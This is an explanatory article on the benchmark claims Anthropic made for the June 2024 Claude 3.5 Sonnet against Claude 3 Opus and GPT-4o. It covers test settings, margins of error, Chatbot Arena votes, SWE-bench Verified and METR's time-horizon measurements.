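# Claude 3.5 Sonnet's launch claims of June 2024: a mid-tier model against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o

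## What Anthropic released and claimed on 20 June 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it. The AI company Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024 at the price of its mid-tier models. Anthropic nonetheless reported that it scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, the company's most expensive model, and that it beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model, on most of the tests for which OpenAI had published a score. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic began selling a different model under the same name, so it helps to call them the June model and the October model.

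### Tiers, prices and availability

A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, a San Francisco company (Goldman, *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, 2024). In March 2024, Anthropic introduced the Claude 3 family in three sizes, each at a different price level. The family's model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, described Opus as the most capable model, Haiku as the fastest and cheapest, and Sonnet as a compromise between the two. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the scores Anthropic reported for Opus consistently beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no other model had done in the year since GPT-4 appeared.

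OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) says the model accepts text, sound, images and video, and matches GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price. Voice was the main novelty, but Anthropic did not compete on it. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Goldman that most business customers had not asked for it. The June comparisons therefore cover only text and still images.

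The prices below for the June model and GPT-4o come from Willison's launch-day note, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The rest are the ones Willison recorded in March.

| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
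| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June model) | June 2024 | $3 | $15 |

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Anthropic says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude. Developers pay separately for the tokens they send (input) and the tokens the model writes back (output). A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 4.5 cents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6.5 cents on GPT-4o and 22.5 cents on Claude 3 Opus.

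Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost exactly one-fifth as much as Opus for any mix of input and output. The comparison with GPT-4o is less exact because the two companies split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token. The rule of thumb for Claude is fewer characters per token, so the same English text uses somewhat more tokens on Claude. If both rules of thumb hold, the June model was about 30% cheaper than GPT-4o for a given text as input and about 14% more expensive for the same text as output.

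Anthropic made the June model free to use on its website, Claude.ai, and in its iPhone app, with higher usage limits for paying subscribers. Developers could use it through Anthropic's own API (the interface through which other software calls the model), Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) confirms the date. The context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 700,000 characters of English, the same as for all three Claude 3 models. Anthropic also said that the June model ran at twice the speed of Claude 3 Opus, but it did not give a speed in tokens per second or explain how it had measured this.

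### The wording of the claims

In the announcement's central sentence, Anthropic described the model as "outperforming competitor models and Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of evaluations". The claim does not cover all evaluations, and the announcement's running text names no competitor. Resellers quickly dropped the "wide range" qualifier. On the same day, AWS repeated the phrase but then told customers they could now get better intelligence than Claude 3 Opus at the cost of Claude 3 Sonnet.

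Anthropic wrote that the model "sets new industry benchmarks", meaning record scores, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short Python programming tasks). It also reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of agentic coding, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. In agentic coding, a model edits and runs code over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic called the model its strongest yet at interpreting images, praised its grasp of nuance and humour but gave no figure for it, and promised a Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Claude 3.5 Opus later that year.

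The figures come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. A model card is a developer's description of a model, its intended uses and its test results. Anthropic regarded the June model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family, so it published eight pages of additions to the March card instead of a new one.

Anthropic's claims about its own models rest on a different kind of evidence from its claims about rivals. Anthropic had access to both the June model and Claude 3 Opus, and it reports their scores under matching settings on thirteen public benchmarks, eight in text and five with images. The June model scores higher on all thirteen. Several other comparisons include no outside model: the internal coding test, a test of finding one sentence in a very long text, tests of whether the model refuses the right requests, and a study in which people chatted with the models and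 chose the better answer. The coding test scores of 64% and 38% therefore compare the June model only with Opus, not with GPT-4o.

Anthropic copied its competitors' scores from published sources. The GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scores come from OpenAI, the Gemini 1.5 Pro scores from Google, and the Llama 3 400B scores from a Meta blog post about an April 2024 snapshot of the model. Cells are empty where a competitor had published nothing. GPT-4o has scores on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead on eight of those. Copying was normal practice and Anthropic footnoted it, but it means each company had tested its own model with its own prompts and software. Whether two scores are comparable depends on testing details that the scores alone don't show.

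### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. The tester's software sends each problem to the model, extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the answer key and reports the percentage correct. For example, GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), so blind guessing scores 25%.

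The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions, depending on how the tester asks them. The tester chooses how many worked examples to give. In a 0-shot test the model sees only the question, while in a 5-shot test it first sees five other questions with their solutions. The tester also chooses whether the model may write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain of thought, or CoT. This matters a good deal because a language model produces text one token at a time and cannot go back to revise, so without chain of thought it has to name an option at once.

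A model's answers to the same questions also vary between runs, because it normally draws each token at random from a set of likely candidates. In the March model card, Anthropic reported very high variance on GPQA for this reason. It ran the Diamond questions ten times, shuffled the order of the options each time and published the mean. The addendum describes no such procedure for the June model, but the published 59.4% suggests an average too, because a single run on 198 questions can produce 59.1% or 59.6% but nothing in between.

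The last relevant setting is majority voting, which Anthropic writes as Maj@32. The model answers each question 32 times, and its most frequent answer is the one that counts. If a model picks the right option in 40% of its attempts and each of three wrong options in 20%, a vote over 32 attempts will usually be right. If the model favours a wrong option, voting makes a correct answer less likely. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) showed the benefit in four language models, whose accuracy rose as the number of sampled answers went from 1 to 40.

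Anthropic published two GPQA scores for the June model, both using chain of thought. The model scored 59.4% with no examples and one answer per question, and 67.2% with five examples and a vote over 32 answers. The Claude 3 Opus scores in Anthropic's March card give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Opus scored 50.4% with no examples, 53.3% with five, and 59.5% with five examples and the vote, so voting added about twice as much as the examples did.

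Under matching settings, the June model leads Claude 3 Opus by 9.0 points on single answers and by 7.7 with voting. Comparing Opus with voting (59.5%) to the June model without it (59.4%) would wrongly suggest that the new model was no improvement. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, 53.6%, is a 0-shot chain-of-thought score, so the comparable score for the June model is 59.4%. That score is also closer to what a customer would have experienced, since voting requires paying for 32 answers.

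Anthropic's claim of a record on MMLU has weaker support, because it rests on a setting for which the addendum has no GPT-4o score. The June model scored 90.4% with five examples and chain of thought, 88.7% with five examples alone, and 88.3% with chain of thought alone. OpenAI had published a GPT-4o score only for the last of these settings, where GPT-4o got 88.7%, slightly more than the June model. Anthropic included these figures in the addendum, with a footnote on OpenAI's method.

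### Two models under one name

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the June model with an upgraded one at the same price and speed, announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Both models are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so only their technical names tell them apart. The June model is claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and the October model is claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022.

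The June and October models perform differently enough that confusing them matters. In a second *Model Card Addendum*, which calls the October model "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)", Anthropic reported that it scored 65.0% on GPQA against 59.4% for the June model, both on single answers, and 78% against 64% on the internal coding test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software faults, the October model solved 49.0% of the problems and the June model 33.4%. But the October model scored a point lower on questions about scanned documents and refused fewer of the harmful requests in one test set (89.2% against 96.4%).

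Later sources use different names for the October model. Amazon and Google list it as "v2". Many users called it Claude 3.6, so Anthropic named its next model 3.7, according to Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic itself later used "Claude Sonnet 3.6" in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The research group Epoch AI lists the June and October models separately. Its page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* gives the October model 133 points on the group's combined index and the June model 130.

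A dated technical name shows which model was used, because Anthropic keeps the model behind that name fixed, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. For models of that period, Anthropic also offered shorter names that pointed to the newest version. A result from late 2024 labelled only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with no date, could belong to either model.

Nobody can now settle such doubts by rerunning the test through Anthropic's API. According to its page *Model deprecations*, the company gave developers notice on 13 August 2025 and retired both models on 28 October 2025, so requests to them fail. An October 2025 version of the page gave the planned date as 22 October in one table and 29 October in another, which may account for other dates in circulation. Cloud resellers set their own dates. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives 19 February 2026 as the shutdown date for the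 June model, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 13 November 2026 for the Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore regions.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, as it announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Outside researchers can therefore still test Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic has made no comparable public offer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so for that model they have to rely on measurements that others made while it was on sale. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so a retest remains possible if Anthropic decides to allow one.

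## Knowledge, image and code-writing scores, and what outside testers measured

Eleven of Anthropic's thirteen public benchmarks allow a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. They range from graduate physics to reading charts and differ a lot in size, so a lead of a few points means more on some than on others.

### What the questions look like

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, skilled people from other fields got 34% right with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got 65%. The 198 Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the 65% is not a human benchmark for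 Diamond. An example on the *GPQA* documentation page for Inspect, a piece of testing software, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy differences. The solver has to work out the uncertainty in each state's energy and pick the one difference large enough to tell them apart, and is scored only on the letter chosen.

MMLU is much broader. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. The test comes with five extra questions per subject to use as worked examples, which is why developers often report a 5-shot score.

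MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The model has to produce a final answer, such as a fraction, rather than choose from options, and that answer must exactly match the answer key once both are in a standard form.

HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The testing software runs the model's code on an average of 7.7 checks per problem, and the code has to pass all of them. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple job-interview questions.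 Their best single-attempt score was 37.7%.

For the MMMU benchmark, Yue, Ni and colleagues (*MMMU*, 2023) collected 11,500 university-level problems in 30 subjects that combine text with images. The images include medical scans, chemical structures and sheet music, and most questions are multiple choice, according to *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025). Anthropic used the benchmark's validation set.

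### The scores

The table includes every row of Anthropic's addendum that has a GPT-4o score. The scores are 0-shot percentages, except for DROP, which is 3-shot and uses F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Test | Material | June model | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.4 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 88.3 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
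| MATH | Competition mathematics | 71.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 92.0 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in many languages | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage of text | 87.1 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| MMMU | University questions with images | 68.3 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 67.7 | 50.5 | 63.8 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 94.7 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
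| ChartQA | Charts | 90.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 95.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

The June model leads Claude 3 Opus by an average of 7.6 points across these eleven rows, with the biggest gain, 17.2 points, on MathVista. It beats GPT-4o on eight of the rows and loses on MMLU, MATH and MMMU, but its average lead over that model is only 1.6 points. If each row were a coin toss, the June model would win eight or more about 11% of the time.

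Anthropic claimed a record on MMLU, but not on MATH or MMMU. The MMLU claim is based on 5-shot scores. In Anthropic's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%, above the only two outside models with 5-shot scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro (85.9%) and Llama 3 400B (86.1%).

GPT-4o's 0.4-point lead over the June model on MMLU is small enough that another tester could get a different result. Anthropic's table has GPT-4o three points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the same test, but Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* puts GPT-4o at 84% and Opus at 85%.

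### How much of a lead could be luck

Anthropic gave no margins of error for these scores, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and treat the questions as a random draw from all the questions of that kind that someone could have written. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is then

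√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

On 198 questions, the June model's 59.4% and GPT-4o's 53.6% each have a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which here is 5.0 points. The June model's 5.8-point lead is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The lead would have to be nearly 10 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

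This calculation is too pessimistic, because the two models answered the same questions. If Diamond happens to contain unusually easy questions, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic itself, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The more the two models agree on which questions are hard, the smaller the error of the difference:

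√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) made such comparisons for a very large number of model pairs and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. On GPQA Diamond that would be 3.5 points. The lead over GPT-4o would then rise to 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 9-point lead over Claude 3 Opus would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 standard errors, which is above the threshold.

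Averaging several answers per question would reduce the error further. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the choice of questions still involves luck. The lead over GPT-4o on GPQA is probably real, but a proper test needs GPT-4o's answers to the individual questions, and Anthropic's table has only the overall score that OpenAI reported.

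The June model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GPT-4o, a lead of about half a standard error if the scores are independent. It solved about twelve more than Claude 3 Opus.

The clearest difference between the June model and GPT-4o is on MATH, where GPT-4o led by 5.5 points. That lead is more than six standard errors if both companies used all 5,000 questions that Miller gives as the size of the test. GPT-4o's 0.4-point lead on MMLU is about one standard error, even with 14,079 questions.

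MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of only 250 problems, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others, so the scores are less precise than the number of questions suggests. When Miller accounted for this with an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.9 to 1.6 points. The June model's leads on MGSM, 0.9 points over Opus and 1.1 over GPT-4o, are too small to mean much.

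### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Some benchmark questions are faulty, and a standard error does not account for that. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a non-negligible share of errors in a subset of MMLU checked by hand. GPQA Diamond has substantially fewer, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), but *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a reworked version with 191 of the 198 questions, notes that one of the original checkers had doubted the answer to several of them. Each Diamond question is worth about half a percentage point.

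*Lie to Me* also argues that wrong labels affect all models alike, since they all face the same questions. This is a fair defence of large gaps, such as the one between the June model and Opus on GPQA, but it is less convincing for a gap of 0.4 points on MMLU, where the order could depend on which model happens to share the answer key's mistakes.

HumanEval has a different weakness. It runs fewer than eight checks per problem, so a faulty program can pass. A later version, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many checks. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) reports that HumanEval+ showed the original had slightly misjudged many models, often by scoring them too high. A small correction could reverse a lead of three problems.

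The other worry is that a model may have seen the questions in training. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. They then published the new problems on GitHub. Anthropic gives April 2024 as the June model's knowledge cutoff, and by then all five of the tests described above had been public for months or years. The addendum mentions no check for leaked questions. Epoch AI warns about leakage for MATH in particular, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with the test. Leakage that helped all three models equally would not change their ranking, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

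### Epoch AI's own tests

Epoch AI itself ran GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems (difficulty 5) on all three models. It used the same software and settings for each, so its comparison with GPT-4o does not depend on two companies using the same test methods. The models could reason before answering but were given no examples, and for most models Epoch AI averaged 16 runs on GPQA and 8 on MATH. These are the results in Epoch AI's listing for the June model, along with the group's combined index.

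| Measure | June model | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 47% | 49% |
| MATH, difficulty 5 | 52% | 37% | 51% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 130 | 126 | 128 |

On GPQA, the models rank in the same order as in Anthropic's table, and the June model leads GPT-4o by 5 points, compared with 5.8 in Anthropic's figures. All three scores are roughly three to five points lower than the published ones. The gap was wider for the October model, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes such differences to test settings, which developers often do not publish in full. When it later compared its own GPQA results with the published scores of eight leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, it found no significant differences. Developers' scores are therefore not generally too high, but scores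 from different testers are hard to compare directly.

More surprisingly, GPT-4o's clear lead on MATH disappeared in Epoch AI's test. Perhaps GPT-4o was stronger mainly on the easier problems, which Epoch AI left out, or perhaps OpenAI's prompts suited it better. GPT-4o also had no lead on a harder exam, the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Anthropic published scores in October 2024 of 9.6% for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.3% for GPT-4o and 7.9% for Claude 3 Opus.

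The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 to the June model and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so the June model's score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. In a September 2026 version of the data, the 90% confidence interval is 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. The June model's 130 is above the entire interval for Opus but inside the one for GPT-4o.

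At its release, the June model ranked first among the 60 models Epoch AI tracked. According to the September 2026 figures, it stayed there for twelve weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top since February 2024 has been about seven weeks.

By December 2026 the June 2024 model had fallen to 164th of 248. The best models score 97% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on the hardest MATH problems. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning it can no longer distinguish between the leading models.

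### Blind votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS ran in 2024, uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site has picked. The visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the names only afterwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote.

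Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns votes into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and picks the scores that best predict the votes. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A) / 400))

where *s* is a model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a 100-point lead means 64%. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, in the sense that their confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place.

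Four days after the launch, LMSYS announced that the June model was first in coding and in hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests, and second overall. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o kept the overall lead. LMSYS ranks each model by how many others are clearly ahead of it, so exactly one model was clearly ahead of the June model overall. None was clearly ahead of it in coding, though it may not have been clearly ahead of the others either.

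The arena also ranked models separately on conversations with images. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 1226 for GPT-4o, 1209 for the June model and 1084 for Claude 3 Opus, based on votes from 10 to 25 June. GPT-4o's lead over the June model is unlikely to be luck, because their confidence intervals do not overlap, but it is small. The 17-point gap means that GPT-4o wins about 52% of the votes between them. (Chou and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would make it 51%.) The June model's 125-point lead over Opus corresponds to about 67%. Anthropic's raters preferred the June model to Opus somewhat less often, in 61% of comparisons on following instructions about images.

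These votes measure how much people like an answer, and people like long, neatly formatted ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate style from content. It added the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that part of a win could be attributed to style. Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists.

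Correcting for style moved the June model from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking of August 2024, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. The May version of GPT-4o also rose, from fifth to second, so style does not explain its overall lead over the June model. On hard prompts, the June model rose from second to joint first, while GPT-4o fell from second to third. LMSYS cautioned that the correction may also remove some real quality, since writing out a chain of reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

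The arena ranking is also weak evidence of how well models handle long documents or extended work, because conversations in the data Chiang and colleagues analysed averaged 1.3 turns and prompts averaged about 95 tokens. Coding made up 19% of the 1.5 million votes they later reported in a conference presentation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised the more serious objection that some companies could test several private variants of a model in the arena and publish only the best result. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores overstates a model's strength even when all the variants are equally good. The distortion depends on how many variants each company tested, so small gaps between companies, such as the 17 points between GPT-4o and the June model, are the hardest to trust.

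## The internal agentic coding evaluation and outside tests of the same ability

Anthropic's internal test, the source of the 64% in the launch announcement, requires changes to a large program that other people wrote, while a HumanEval problem requires one short function. The internal test is closer to a programmer's daily work, but outsiders can check much less of it.

### How the internal test works

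A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which the program's maintainers review before accepting it. Anthropic took real pull requests from open-source projects, including bug fixes and new features. For each one, the model receives the project's code and an ordinary-language description of the desired improvement.

The model then works in a loop, searching the code, opening and editing files, running the program, checking the result and correcting its mistakes. A solution usually involves three or four files and sometimes as many as twenty. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access, so it cannot look up how the project's programmers solved the problem.

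After the model submits its code, the testing software runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as it should. Some of them check the new fix or feature. The model has no access to the tests, and its code must pass all of them, so a solution that fixes the bug but breaks something else fails.

The table shows Anthropic's four scores from June 2024 and two from October, when Anthropic ran the same test on the October model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a new small model. The last column gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the same kind.

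| Model | Internal test | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| October model | 78% | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% |
| June model | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21% | not published |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 7.2% |

Anthropic did not publish the number or names of the problems in its internal test, the margins of error, or the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Without the number of problems, readers cannot calculate a standard error. The 26-point lead over Opus is still unlikely to be luck, because a gap that large would be statistically significant with as few as 30 problems. The unpublished scaffold matters more, because Anthropic may have developed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mind.

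Anthropic's test included no outside models, but Opus was a strong baseline. Aider, an open-source tool for programming with a language model, has its own test of 133 Python exercises, in which a model that fails sees the failed checks and tries again. In March 2024 Opus solved 68.4% of them, the highest score Aider had recorded, though only a few points above GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Sonnet solved 54.9%. It could edit code reliably only by sending back whole files, which limited it to small ones. If it had the same trouble in Anthropic's test, that would help explain its 21% score there.

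Anthropic's human raters saw a smaller difference between the June model and Opus, preferring the June model's help with coding in 60% of comparisons. But they were judging conversations, and a modest advantage at each step can add up over a long task where one uncorrected mistake is enough to cause failure.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the researchers behind an older test, SWE-bench, released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024, after Anthropic had launched the June model. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code. Hidden tests then check that the new code resolves the issue without breaking anything that worked before.

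Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a setting has no effect. To pass, the model's code must display a warning with the exact wording the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 problems, with three developers checking each one. If any of the three found a serious flaw, OpenAI dropped the problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample, including some problems that were probably fine, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes to fix and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

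Five Claude models have scores on both the internal test and SWE-bench Verified, and the two tests rank them in the same order, which suggests that the tests measure much the same ability. The June model solved 167 of the 500 public problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Opus solved 111. This lead of 11.2 percentage points is less than half the lead on the internal test, but it is about four standard errors if the two scores are independent. The results are closer in relative terms, as the June model solved 1.7 times as many problems as Opus on the internal test and 1.5 times as many on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic has not explained why all its models score so much lower on the public test. The problems may be harder, or the scaffolds may differ.

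Anthropic's October results also include TAU-bench, which tests multi-step work by having a model play a customer-service agent who has to follow a company's rules. The June model handled 62.6% of the retail cases correctly, compared with 45.1% for Opus. Its lead was much smaller on the harder airline cases, where it scored 36.0% and Opus scored 34.5%.

### Why GPT-4o's 33.2% is not a tie

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or 166 problems, one fewer than the June model solved, but the two scores come from different scaffolds. A scaffold can affect scores greatly. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the original test, OpenAI found published GPT-4 scores ranging from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

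OpenAI ran GPT-4o once with each of several open-source scaffolds and reported the best result, which came from Agentless. Choosing the best result tends to favour GPT-4o slightly, although OpenAI did not adapt the scaffolds to its model.

Anthropic used a single scaffold for all its models and described it in a post for developers. It consists of a short prompt, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model decides each step and continues until it considers the work finished or fills its context window. Anthropic refined the details through testing. For example, it made the editing tool accept only complete file paths because models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in.

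Anthropic optimised this scaffold for the October model. The comparison between the June model and Opus is still fair, but either might have scored higher with a scaffold designed around it. These figures don't show whether GPT-4o would have beaten the June model under the same conditions.

### Working fixes that fail, and Epoch AI's "Flawed" label

Because the tests are hidden, a model often treats a failed attempt as a success. Anthropic read through failed attempts and found that some had failed for good reason, such as a quick patch where the code needed a deeper change. It also found attempts that solved the problem in a way that did not match the original tests, and correct solutions that failed because of faults in the testing setup.

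Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* notes that some problems may still be ambiguous despite the developers' checks, and puts the error rate at 5–10%, or 25 to 50 of the 500 problems. Errors on this scale could easily account for the difference between scores of 167 and 166, but are much less likely to account for the June model's lead of 56 problems over Opus.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its computers. It also deletes each project's history after the issue, where a model could find the human solution. After Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher, another sign of how much these results depend on the software around the model.

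Models may also have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI warns that models trained on internet text have probably seen some of the material, since the projects are public. Anthropic's internal test has a similar weakness. Anthropic never published its selection of problems, but they were based on pull requests from public projects, and it did not report whether those pull requests were newer than the models' training data.

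### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own, ran the June model, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on the same tasks with the same scaffold. Before the launch, it had done what Anthropic called an initial exploration of the June model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on the June model, dated 30 October 2024, in partnership with Anthropic. METR takes no payment for such evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

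*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, compares all three models. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends on it.

To measure this, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For a minority of tasks, researchers had to estimate the time. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

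1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *β* is 1, the chance is 80% for a task a quarter as long as *h* and 20% for one four times as long.

The 170 tasks come from three collections. The shortest are 66 decisions that take a person less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. All three models got at least 98% of these right. Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are AI research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. The table gives the time horizons and the average success rates on the longer tasks.

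| Model | Time horizon | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| June model | 18.2 minutes | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 25% | 0% |

The June model's time horizon of 18 minutes is about twice as long as GPT-4o's and almost three times as long as that of Opus. That is longer than a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and shorter than a 56-minute task to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the time horizon, which for the June model would be roughly three to five minutes.

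The human times come from capable people who are new to the code. When METR gave contractors some real tasks from one of its own projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One task took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An 18-minute task in METR's collection may therefore take only a few minutes for someone who knows the code well.

METR may have given the June model an advantage. Its engineers spent two to three weeks of work improving the scaffold for that model, and about as much on OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o and Opus, which used the June model's scaffold with minor changes at most, might have done better with equal attention.

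### Margins of error and versions

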